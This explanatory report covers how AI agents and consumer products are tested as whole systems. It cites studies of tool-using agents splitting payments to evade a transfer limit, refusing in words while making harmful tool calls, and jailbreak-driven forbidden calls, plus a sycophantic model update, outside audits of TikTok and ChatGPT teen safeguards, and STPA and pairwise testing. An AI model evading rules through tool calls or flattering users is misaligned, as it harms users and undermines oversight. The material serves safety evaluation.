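Unlike a harmful answer, a tool call can do damage immediately, without a person acting on it. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, in a simulated bank. The models had to keep each transfer to $1,000 or less and were prohibited from splitting a larger payment to avoid the limit.

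The design implies 250 different requests, 50 of each of five kinds: plain requests, and requests that described the transfer ambiguously, required arithmetic, appealed to authority or mentioned an emergency. None was written as an attack. Each model received every request in three conditions: no tools, a transfer tool that allowed violations, and a transfer tool that blocked them. The researchers turned off randomness in the models' output. The table compares violations in the written replies with violations attempted or completed through the tool.

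| Kind of request | Llama, text only | Llama, with tools | Mistral, text only | Mistral, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Ambiguous | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Appeals to authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

The abstract says that both models complied perfectly in text, but Mistral did not. For emergencies, Mistral did no worse with tools than without them. Llama's results are much more striking because it broke the rule in most of the plain cases.

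However, the two conditions measure different behavior. Without tools, a model could break the rule only by giving bad advice, so its refusal to take an action is weak evidence of restraint. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, point out that the design also lacks a condition in which the model can see the tool but is told to reply in words. Without that condition, the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing a tool from the effect of being able to use it.

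### Attempts that a filter stops

Yu, Carroll and Bentley distinguish attempted violations from completed ones. They report that Llama attempted a violation on 82 percent of requests that required arithmetic and completed one on 41 percent. They conclude that enforcement hid about half of the model's unsafe behavior.

That conclusion doesn't follow from their design. The 41 percent comes from the condition in which the bank blocked nothing, so enforcement can't have stopped the rest. The figures may instead reflect the split between 50 runs with blocking and 50 without. If Llama tried to break the rule in 41 runs of each kind, it attempted 82 violations in 100 runs and completed the 41 that weren't blocked. The difference would then show only that blocking was on in half of the runs.

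The distinction still matters. Suppose a filter blocks 99 percent of forbidden transfers, and in a test of 1,000 requests the old version of a model attempts 10 forbidden transfers and a new version attempts 100.

Completed violations = attempted violations × (1 − share blocked)

The expected number of completed violations is 0.1 for the old version and 1 for the new. A test that counts only completed harm would probably find none or one in either case, and testers would conclude that the product is still safe. They would miss a tenfold change in the model because the filter masks it. The change would become obvious as soon as the filter failed or the model found a route that the filter didn't cover.

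A company can reasonably rely on a good filter, since what matters to the customer is whether the money leaves the account. But it has to count the attempts to know how much it depends on that filter.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured attempts and leaks separately in 17,420 runs with six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In their simulated workplaces, rules that blocked forbidden tool calls and redacted personal data reduced leaks for all six models, but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted a forbidden call. The lack of effect on attempts was almost inevitable, because a model learned that the rules were active only when they blocked a call, and by then the run already counted as an attempt. Most of the forbidden requests used jailbreak techniques, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

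Filters also struggle with actions. In one example from the bank experiment, the agent made a forbidden $2,000 payment as two $1,000 transfers. A filter that checked each transfer against the limit would have approved both. A classifier built for prose would have even less information, because a $1,000 transfer contains no alarming words. Whether the transfer is harmful depends on the agent's other calls and on what the user is allowed to do.

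The evidence that prose classifiers judge actions badly is mostly indirect. Llama Guard's poor performance on documents suggests that a classifier can lose accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text. Even on chatbot replies, the three safety classifiers that Indira Saravanan and Fraser used agreed only moderately overall. None of these experiments ran a prose classifier on tool calls and measured what it missed.

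### Refusals learned in chats

Another possible mechanism is that models learn to refuse in conversation but do so less reliably in other settings. Rodríguez and colleagues tested eight open models on harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a set of requests with matching simulated tools, changing the setting one step at a time. The table gives the refusal rates for four of the models.

| Model | Plain chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools visible, told to reply in words | Tools visible, told to use them |
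|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Telling a model to behave as an agent made little difference until it had tools. Making the tools visible accounted for 23 to 62 percent of the full decline in safety across the eight models, even though the instructions still asked for a reply in words. Models that were almost equally safe in a chat differed greatly in safety when they could act, so chat results alone would have been a poor guide to which model to give tools.

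The researchers then examined the models' internal representations and found that these distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones in both settings. With tools, however, a request had to register as more harmful before the model refused it. The weakness therefore seems to lie in the step from recognizing harm to refusing. The study doesn't establish which stage of training caused this. Some of the decline may also come from a difference in measurement, because a classifier judged the chat replies, while the researchers checked for harmful tool calls in the setting with tools.

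Training on written refusals can still help when models use tools. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven open models a tool for reading web pages and 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant page. They then trained each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. None of the examples involved a tool.

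| Model | Harmful requests that led to a tool call, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% | 50.7% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 84.5% | 29.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 89.9% | 28.4% |

These three models still used the tool for at least 95 percent of harmless requests. The training also damaged ordinary tool use in the other four, so any decline in their harmful calls is weak evidence of refusal. With only one training run per model, these results are early evidence that text safeguards have some effect on actions.

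The safeguards carry over only partly. Before the extra training, 33.6 percent of the harmful tool calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. Cartagena and Teixeira found 219 similar cases under a prompt that emphasized safety, about 5 percent of the runs that asked for forbidden data. They scored only the final reply, so in some of those cases the model may have opened confidential records and then withheld them, which is better than sharing them but still a violation.

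Counting only tool calls can also be misleading. Mistral 7B called the web tool for 8 percent of the harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models Nawal and colleagues tested. But it often answered without the tool, and 67 percent of all its replies were harmful.

### Image tools and the models of 2026

Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, tested 11 models on three sets of requests that combine a picture with a harmful question. The models could use tools to zoom in, label objects, read text in the image and run code. The table gives the share of harmful requests that five models from 2026 failed to refuse.

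| Model and release date | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | 20.8% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo (2026) | 38.7% | 51.3% |

All 11 models did worse with tools, by 2.3 to 12.6 percentage points. For GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini, most of the failures with tools reflect a weakness they also had without tools. The increase in failures was much smaller than in the AgentHarm experiment, where the instructions explicitly told the models to act. Takehi and colleagues found a larger rise, from 33.1 to 48.2 percent, when they compared Gemini 3 Flash with Google's own version that has built-in image tools. They couldn't control those tools, so other differences between the two products may have contributed.

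Another experiment tested whether the information that tools return causes the failures. It replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original picture unchanged. The failure rate was about 34 percent with either tool, so new information from zooming can't explain these failures. In RAG, however, a document that contains the answer plainly matters.

Takehi and colleagues suspect instead that a harmful request loses influence as tool results accumulate after it. The request is still in the prompt, unlike the instruction that Summer Yue's agent probably lost to compaction. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures became more common as the model made more tool calls. The causation could also run the other way, because a model that is going to help has more reason to keep using tools.

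Repeating the request and the picture just before the final answer reduced failures by an average of 7.6 percent. This is better evidence because the researchers chose when to do it. To attribute the gain to the tools, they would also need to repeat the request to models without tools, since that might make those models refuse more often too.

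## Outside tests of live products

Assistants in laboratory experiments usually lack a commercial product's full set of safeguards, so some researchers test the finished product from outside the company. Their results include the effect of every component, even those they don't know about. But they can't remove a component to see what changes unless the company lets users turn it off.

Researchers often test a feed or a search function by opening accounts, giving each one an age and sometimes a history, and recording what it receives. They can learn what real people receive by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that copies their feeds. Testers of a chatbot write the user's side of a conversation in advance, send it from several accounts and score the replies.

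### Twitter's ranked feed and a chronological one

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared two versions of each participant's Twitter feed. The study ran for about two weeks in February 2023 with 806 people in the United States. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking algorithm and covered the page so that participants couldn't read them early. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, answering questions such as how angry the author seemed and whether they wanted to see tweets like this one.

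The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the ratings normally vary.

| Rating | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger of the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger of the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
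| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the ranked feed would seem angrier than a random chronological one about 63 percent of the time with a difference of 0.47, and 52 percent of the time with a difference of 0.06. With no difference, the figure would be 50 percent.

The ranked feed was therefore more divisive, and users wanted its political tweets less than those they would have seen without ranking. Yet in Twitter's own A/B tests, people had spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. The result fits what Facebook's data scientists found about angry reactions, but this study's data are public. Because readers may misjudge the tone of people they disagree with, Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the text and got similar results.

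The study compares two feeds for the same person, so differences between people can't explain the result. But the study doesn't establish that Twitter's components conflict. Hostility toward political opponents often breaks no rule, so Twitter's safety layer may never have been meant to reduce it.

Labeling the same tweets for rule violations would bring the test much closer. The share of violating tweets in the ranked feed, divided by their share in the chronological feed, would approximate w, the ranker's boost in the formula for prevalence. One round with all 806 people yields 8,060 tweets from each feed. If 0.1 percent of the chronological tweets broke the rules and the ranker boosted such tweets fivefold, the researchers would expect to find 8 in the chronological feed and 40 in the ranked one. With a twofold boost they would expect 8 and 16, a difference that could be due to chance.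 Even if the difference were clear, the ratio would combine the ranker's boost with the effect of any demotions, because demotions lower a tweet's score and a chronological feed doesn't use scores. Only the company could separate the two, by running the ranker with its demotions off.

The ranker also influences the chronological feed. People follow accounts that the ranker once showed them, and authors may have learned to write posts that it ranks highly, so the measured difference could be smaller than the ranker's full effect. However, the ratings record immediate reactions. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Guess and others on Facebook and Instagram, which found that ranking had no significant effect on users' general dislike of the other party over up to three months.

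The researchers also reordered each person's roughly 20 tweets by what that person said they wanted. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the ranked one. However, it reduced hostility mainly toward the reader's own side and left out many tweets from the other side. Breaking ties in favor of less hostile tweets largely avoided this problem.

### Search suggestions on children's TikTok accounts

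In 2025 the campaign group Global Witness tested TikTok's search suggestions. According to CNN's Nicolaci da Costa, the group posed as 13-year-olds to set up seven accounts in the UK, using phones it had reset to clear their search history. It turned on restricted mode, which is supposed to limit sexually suggestive content, among other things.

Newser's *TikTok Search Prompts Expose Teens to Adult Content* (2025) reports that three of the seven accounts received sexualized suggestions as soon as the testers used the search bar, and that all seven reached pornography within a few clicks. Egypt Independent quotes Global Witness's conclusion that TikTok's "search algorithms actively push minors towards pornographic content."

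TikTok said it acted immediately once it knew of the problem, according to Capital Business' *TikTok recommends porn to children, says report*. Newser reports that the company removed the content and improved its search suggestions. TikTok also says it removes about 6 million underage accounts a month, but that has little bearing on this test, because TikTok allows 13-year-olds accounts.

Since the accounts had no history, TikTok can't have inferred an interest in pornography from earlier searches. The test doesn't establish what went wrong. Restricted mode may never have covered search suggestions, which would be a gap in the safety layer. Or its filter may have missed disguised words, since one suggestion contained a misspelled term for pornography. The components may also have conflicted. If the suggestion system learned disguised terms from other users' popular searches, it could have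 worked as intended and still led children to material the filters had missed.

Somebody had also altered the hardcore videos to get past moderation, according to The Christian Institute's *TikTok blasted for suggesting hardcore porn to 13-year-olds*. This part of the failure was an outside attack, but few children see such a video until something directs them to it.

Global Witness could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If sexualized suggestions were equally common with restricted mode on and off, the setting probably wouldn't affect suggestions. If testers ignored the suggestions, typed ordinary searches and rarely reached pornography, the suggestions would be the more likely cause. Eltaher, Gajula and colleagues made similar comparisons in a study of TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. They used accounts for users aged 13 and 18, and analyzed 3,000 recommended videos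 from sessions that either involved only scrolling or began with a search. This design can test whether younger accounts get more protection and whether searching weakens it.

Seven accounts are enough to prove that a problem exists, but not to measure how common it is. Even if they were a random sample of new accounts, 3 out of 7 would be compatible with a true rate from about 10 to 82 percent. JURIST's *TikTok ‘rabbit holes’ still drive youth towards suicidal content* (2025) reports that Amnesty International's test of TikTok in France used only three accounts. Agreement between groups is stronger evidence than a few extra accounts would be. People vs Big Tech's *TikTok’s parental controls fail to protect children* describes another test in which new accounts for 13-year-olds received search suggestions promoting self-harm, eating disorders and suicide, even with restricted mode on.

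Testers also behave differently from children. Someone looking for failures will click on an explicit suggestion that many 13-year-olds would ignore, so the number of clicks measures how easily a child could find pornography, not how often children find it.

### ChatGPT before and after its teen mode

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. It is a set of instructions, classifiers, settings and interface features, not a separate model. OpenAI turns it on for ChatGPT users it knows or suspects to be 13 to 17. In October, the advocacy group Common Sense Media published an assessment that called ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18. The group receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026).

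Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the assessment by the group's research arm, covers more than 4,000 prompts. Testers sent about half before the launch and half afterwards. Many protections held. ChatGPT refused sexual role-play and generally gave no instructions for suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and clinicians judged much of its crisis advice sound. The table lists the five main areas of failure, along with OpenAI's replies as reported in Fried's *Not safe for kids* (2026).

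| Area | Finding | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Parental alerts | No alerts on more than a dozen new accounts | Much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking |
| Crisis referrals | Missing from 26% of replies that needed one | Its own data show more hotline notices for minors |
| Friend-like talk | Mostly the same as before the launch | None reported |
| Study mode | Teens can leave it during hours set by a parent, and ChatGPT then does the homework | This flexibility is intentional |
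| Age detection | Adult accounts never switched to teen mode, even when the user claimed to be 13 | A prediction can take up to two weeks |

The disagreement over Study mode is about policy. OpenAI chose to let teens leave the mode, and its help page says only that new chats start in it.

The age test was too short to be conclusive. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered as 19-year-olds, but OpenAI says its age predictor may need twice that long. Still, ChatGPT acknowledged in its replies that the user was 13 while the account stayed in adult mode. Either this information did not reach the age predictor or the predictor gave it too little weight. OpenAI says it deliberately requires several signals and adds some protections in the meantime.

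### Why no alert arrived

In the main test of alerts, testers linked each new account to a parent's account and then played one of four teenagers in crisis. Conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All contained explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and none triggered an alert.

Alerts did arrive on two older accounts, which testers had used for weeks with prompts about many conditions. Before the launch, one account received two alerts from 990 prompts. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of those prompts warranted a crisis resource. The alerts came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, the other account received two alerts from 450 prompts, 251 of them serious, and both came within an hour of testing on the relevant topic.

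The Youth AI Safety Institute infers that alerts depend on an account's accumulated history, not on the severity of what a teen writes. But the older accounts also had far more time to finish linking, which OpenAI says takes about three hours. When the institute checked, some of the new accounts had been linked for less than three hours. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, says in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that "several" had been linked for longer. If "several" means four, getting no alerts would be fairly unsurprising even if the system sent one in half of such cases, because all four would go without an alert about 6 percent of the time.

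Two of the four invented teenagers had eating disorders, but OpenAI did not turn on eating-disorder alerts until September 10, more than two weeks after the second round of testing began. Any conversations these two had before that date could not have triggered an eating-disorder alert.

A better test would link every account a day in advance. Testers would then leave some accounts unused, use some for a month of homework questions and others for a month of troubled conversations, and finally run the same crisis script on all of them. If only the accounts with troubled conversations produced alerts, their history would be the likely reason. Even then, only OpenAI could tell from its logs whether a classifier had scored the script too low on the other accounts, a reviewer had dismissed the flags or the message to the parent had failed.

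### Shorter replies and fewer hotlines

Psychiatrists had chosen 201 prompts in advance that called for a crisis resource, and testers sent these to accounts of 13-year-olds in both periods.

| The reply mentioned | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any resource, including general medical help | 77% | 74% |
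| A trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The drop in "any resource" amounts to about six replies and could easily be chance. The ten-point drop in hotline mentions is harder to dismiss as chance, but it combines large changes in opposite directions. Hotline mentions fell from 63 to 3 percent on depression and rose from 4 to 58 percent on substance use.

Replies also became about half as long, and the share containing a question fell from nearly all to 13 percent. Many of the earlier questions had checked whether the teen was in immediate danger. If OpenAI shortened replies to make them more readable, that change may also have cut hotlines and safety questions, which would be a component conflict. But more replies mentioned a trusted adult, so new safety instructions may instead have changed the advice. The Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may also have updated the underlying model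 between July and September.

Testers could have used adult accounts as a control by sending the same prompts from them in both periods. If hotline mentions on those accounts had also fallen, say from 33 to 24 percent, most of the decline on teen accounts would probably have come from the model, since the teen settings don't apply to adults.

OpenAI's claim that minors saw more hotline notices could also be true. The number would rise if more teenagers used ChatGPT, or if it offered hotlines where nobody needed them. In the institute's tests, 27 of 30 replies about ADHD included a crisis resource that the clinicians considered unnecessary. OpenAI would have to publish the share of serious conversations that received a hotline notice, not just say that the total rose.

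Two incidents look more like component conflicts, though each is a single observation. Late in a conversation with a supposed teenager who had not slept for four days and was hearing voices, ChatGPT asked which of two replies the user preferred, as part of a test of a new version. The feedback tool worked as intended, but it appeared when the user's attention should have been on safety guidance. In another chat, a tester described symptoms of psychosis, then claimed to be joking and asked ChatGPT to forget what they had said. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, although it also recommended talking to an adult. The deletion may have erased a warning that the safety layer could have used in later conversations. Outsiders can't see whether OpenAI kept the warning in a separate safety summary.

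### The same script with memory off

The institute left memory on, the default setting, throughout. This is realistic, but replies to later prompts could reflect earlier ones. The institute used one account to describe symptoms of more than a dozen conditions within weeks, which hardly any real teenager would do.

Outsiders can test the effect of memory because parents with linked accounts can manage saved memories, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. They could also test the effect of tone. Teens can make ChatGPT warmer and more enthusiastic, according to Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, but the October assessment did not test those settings. Running the assessment's 168 prompts about friendship and feelings at several levels of warmth would show whether personalization weakens the rule against acting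 like a friend.

In an invented example, testers send the same crisis prompts from adult and teen accounts, with memory off and on. The table shows the share of replies that lack a needed referral.

| | Memory off | Memory on |
|---|---|---|
| Adult account | 40% | 42% |
| Teen account | 15% | 30% |

The teen safeguards prevent 25 missed referrals per 100 prompts with memory off, but only 12 with it on. This 13-point difference is an interaction effect, and it would be good evidence that memory makes the safeguards less effective. A test of teen accounts at their default settings would find only the 30 percent rate of missed referrals, and testers might blame the safeguards alone.

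Running all four versions on the same days would keep a model update from affecting only some of them. The test would also need to be large, because with 200 prompts in each group, chance alone would produce an interaction of at least 13 points about one time in twenty.

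## Testing the whole product before launch

A company can switch off nearly any part of its own product for testing, and can do so before anyone depends on the product, while outside testers can switch off only the features that the company lets users switch off. The company also knows how the components connect, so it can review the design for conflicts before running any tests.

### Finding conflicts on paper

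Leveson's method for this, STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), comes from safety engineering, and the aviation, rail and car industries use it. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that examining parts separately is enough only if, among other things, the parts behave the same alone as together, they do not affect one another through feedback loops, and analysts can study their interactions two at a time.

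One of the book's examples comes from Washington State, where a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device disabled the cars on a moving ferry, and the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks removed them. The device worked as intended, and a test in the rental company's parking lot would have found nothing wrong.

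To see how STPA works, suppose a company is about to launch an assistant with long-term memory. The company trained the model partly on an engagement reward, which favors answers that bring users back. A classifier scores each message for self-harm, and if the score passes 90 percent, a rule shows a hotline and adds a crisis instruction to the model's prompt.

The analysts begin with losses, the outcomes that the company and its users cannot accept. The main loss here is a user's death or injury after the assistant ignored signs of danger. The analysts then name the hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. One hazard is that the assistant carries on as normal with a user who has disclosed a suicide plan. This can last for weeks before anyone is harmed, so the company may have time to notice and stop it.

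Next, the analysts draw a diagram of who controls what. A controller can be a person, a team or a piece of software. Each needs feedback to choose the right action.

| Controller | What it controls | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Training team | The weight of the engagement reward | Ratings and return visits |
| Memory system | Which stored facts go into the prompt | The user's current message |
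| Model | The reply | The conversation, the stored facts and any crisis instruction |
| Classifier and its rule | The hotline and the crisis instruction | The user's current message |

The drawing already shows two gaps. The classifier gets no input from memory, so its rule can't respond to what a user disclosed last week. The training team receives no information about users in crisis, so it could raise the engagement reward without learning how the change affects them.

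The analysts then use STPA's four categories to look for ways each control action could be unsafe. The table applies these categories to the rule's action, which is to show the hotline and add the crisis instruction.

| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It does not happen | A user disclosed a plan last week, today's question looks harmless, and the rule does nothing |
| It happens when it should not | A nurse who urgently needs advice about a patient gets a hotline instead |
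| It happens at the wrong time | The hotline appears after the model has given a dangerous answer |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The crisis instruction disappears as soon as the user changes the subject |

Finally, the analysts trace how the assistant could end up in the hazardous state. The rule may be wrong, perhaps because its 90 percent threshold is too high. The feedback may be incomplete because the classifier scores only today's message. The crisis instruction may fail to reach the model if compaction drops it from a long conversation. Or the instruction may reach the model but have little effect because the engagement reward has trained the model to keep people talking.

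A bad threshold or a classifier without a history is a weakness of the safety layer alone. The instruction lost in compaction and the habit trained by the reward are conflicts between components, because compaction and the reward both work as intended. The analysts turn each cause into a requirement and a test. For example, to test how the product responds to earlier disclosures, they would disclose a plan in one conversation and ask an innocent-looking question in the next.

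Software can enforce some requirements as rules. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves calendar clashes. A user books an appointment at a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. Nobody attacked the agent, and reading the calendar and sending email are both useful features.

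The researchers started with what each person stands to lose and derived two requirements, that the agent must promptly notify everyone about a change and that it must not reveal private reasons. They then wrote rules about which data may flow into an email and checked a simplified model of the system with software that explores every sequence of steps up to a set length. The software quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them. This approach works for an agent with three tools and a narrow job, but writing such a rule to stop an assistant from becoming too flattering would be much harder.

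### What STPA has found and what it costs

Google's experience suggests that missing feedback is a common problem. An article by Google engineers, published by the computing association USENIX, describes a program that reduced the computing quota of any service that consistently used less than its share. In 2021 the program received a usage figure that was too low and calculated a quota far below what a critical service needed. It delayed the cut for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but nobody received a notice. The cut then caused a significant outage, although the program had worked as designed.

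Two detailed applications to frontier AI concern agents that companies use internally, not consumer chatbots. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a typical coding agent and its safeguards from public documents. A language model drafted about 250 scenarios that could lead to a loss, and another sorted them into 35 general types.

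In one type of failure, the safety staff correctly decide to stop the agent, but approval takes so long that the damage is already done. In another, the agent's output is safe alone but creates a vulnerability when combined with existing parts of the system. In a third, feedback accurately measures the wrong thing, as also happened when OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings to approve the flattering GPT-4o update.

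Tests of the model alone would not reveal these problems. But Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that any of them occurs in practice, and they note that other analysts would probably draw the system differently. Their study is evidence that STPA identifies plausible hazards, but not that it finds most of the real ones.

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) compared the method's results with a published outline of a safety argument for an internal research agent. STPA identified technical, human and organizational causes of harm that the outline had not made explicit, including some that arise when every process runs as designed. The comparison somewhat favors STPA because the outline was never meant to be complete, and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes. The companies' safety frameworks mention workshops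 and expert discussions but describe no systematic way to identify hazards.

Leveson and Thomas say that STPA found every cause that older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. They wrote the STPA handbook, so independent figures would be more convincing. According to Mylius, two Google engineers spent five months part-time on a pilot, and finding the same defects at the design stage would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. According to the USENIX article, later analyses took "engineer-weeks" each and found hundreds of scenarios.

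Those figures don't seem to include the time it takes to learn the method. Holthaus writes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that a typical drawing has only 10 to 15 boxes, but people struggle to choose the right level of detail. About half of those who registered for the first three-day workshop came, and most people who have attended a workshop have not tried STPA on their own system.

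Language models could do some of the work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) identifies cost, rather than value, as the main limit on the method's use. It also applies STPA to an AI tool that performs STPA and finds new hazards, such as a tampered product description that steers the analysis. If a company used its own model to draft the scenarios, people would still need to check the drawing.

### Switching two components on and off

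The company can use STPA to identify that memory and the engagement reward might combine badly, but not to measure how often they do. For that, it has to run the assistant on the same crisis conversations with each component on and off. In this invented result, the harm rate is the share of conversations in which the assistant gives a harmful reply.

| | Engagement reward off | Engagement reward on |
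|---|---|---|
| Memory off | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Memory on | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Memory alone adds 0.1 percentage points and the reward alone adds 0.2, so each looks harmless. If these effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 2.3 percent, but it is 4.3 percent. The interaction effect is the difference:

Interaction effect = (both on − memory only) − (reward only − neither)

= (4.3 − 2.1) − (2.2 − 2.0) = 2.0 percentage points

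The first bracket is what the reward adds when memory is on, and the second is the same quantity when memory is off. PS-Bench, which sent harmful requests with and without stored memories, fills only half of such a table because memory is the only component it switches.

A company can turn memory off with a setting, but a reward has already changed the model during training, so testing the product without that reward requires training another version. This is expensive, though OpenAI made many versions of the GPT-4o update before choosing one. Turning off a self-harm safeguard for real users in crisis would be indefensible, so tests without the safeguard need scripted or simulated users.

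The company can decide whether to launch by comparing 4.3 percent with 2.0 percent, which shows that the new product is more dangerous than the old one. The interaction effect helps it choose a repair. In this example, removing either component would eliminate most of the added harm, so the company could keep the one that users value more. Testing more configurations would not have helped OpenAI with that update, because its launch tests did not measure sycophancy.

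### How many conversations a test needs

Harmful replies are rare, so small tests give unreliable rates. A standard formula estimates how many conversations each configuration needs:

Conversations per configuration = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two harm rates. The number 7.85 gives the test 80 percent power (an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists) and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. Distinguishing a 2 percent rate from a 4 percent rate takes about 1,140 conversations per configuration, but distinguishing 2.0 percent from 2.2 percent takes about 81,000. The team behind the engagement reward could therefore run a large test with memory off and honestly report no detectable effect.

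An interaction needs a larger sample because it depends on four measured rates instead of two, and each adds random error, so the top of the formula has four terms. Detecting the 2.0-point interaction in the table takes about 2,000 conversations per configuration, or 8,000 in all, compared with 2,280 in all for a simple difference between 2 and 4 percent. An interaction half as large would need roughly four times as many conversations as the 2.0-point one.

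These figures also hold only if the conversations are independent. A thousand runs of the same ten scripts would give a precise estimate for those scripts but a poor one for users in general.

### Six configurations for ten components

Ten components that can each be on or off have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, configurations. At 1,140 conversations each, testing them all would take almost 1.2 million conversations. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose far fewer configurations, which engineers call pairwise coverage. Every pair of components must be tested at least once in each of four settings: both on, both off, and each on without the other. Ten components form 45 pairs, which makes 180 settings, and six tests can cover them all. This table shows one such set of tests, with the components labeled A to J.

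| Test | Components switched on | Components switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All ten | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D | E, F, G, H, I, J |
| 3 | A, E, F, G | B, C, D, H, I, J |
| 4 | B, E, H, I | A, C, D, F, G, J |
| 5 | C, F, H, J | A, B, D, E, G, I |
| 6 | D, G, I, J | A, B, C, E, F, H |

Each component is on in exactly three tests, and no two components have identical or opposite schedules. If no test had A on and B off, B would be on in all three of A's tests, and their schedules would be identical. If A and B were never on together, B would be on exactly when A was off, and their schedules would be opposite. Every on/off combination of every pair must therefore appear in the table.

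There are 20 ways to choose three tests out of six, and they form ten opposite pairs. Taking one from each pair gives ten schedules, so six tests can cover ten components but not eleven. In general, the most components that N tests can cover is the number of ways to choose N/2 (rounded up) items from N − 1. Seven tests can cover 15 components and ten can cover 126, enough for a feed with a hundred prediction models if engineers could switch each one off.

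Product settings often can't be combined freely. For instance, a safety summary of past conversations can't work if the product stores nothing from them. Serra and colleagues explain that finding the smallest set of tests becomes much harder when some pairs of settings are impossible, although approximate methods often find it.

Pairwise coverage can also miss harms that depend on three components. Suppose A is memory, B is the engagement reward and C is the hotline, which is unavailable in some countries. If harm occurs only when A and B are on and C is off, none of the six tests will find it, because C is on in every test where A and B are both on. Three components have eight possible on/off settings, so there are 960 across all groups of three, and six tests can cover at most 720 of them.

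Serra and colleagues say that most faults come from interactions among a few components. *A Review of Pair-wise Testing* (2016) describes research that considered testing pairs insufficient for mission-critical software. It also cites a finding by NIST, the US standards institute, that failures involve at most four to six factors. For this reason, *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) treats coverage of factor combinations as a supplement to other methods, such as random testing.

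In ordinary software, a single test may be enough to expose a fault. A chatbot's harm is measured as a rate, so each of the six configurations needs about a thousand conversations, and even then the six rates aren't enough to identify which of the 45 pairs is responsible. If harm doubles in tests 1 and 2 only, the cause could be any two of A, B, C and D, or a larger group of them. The six tests can show that there is a problem, but the company then has to run more configurations to find the cause. If a pair already looks suspicious after STPA, testing all four combinations of its settings directly is better.

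### What the test has to copy

These numbers are useful only if the tested configuration resembles the one users get. Most of the conflicts described so far arise under conditions other than a short chat on a new account, which is a convenient setup to test.

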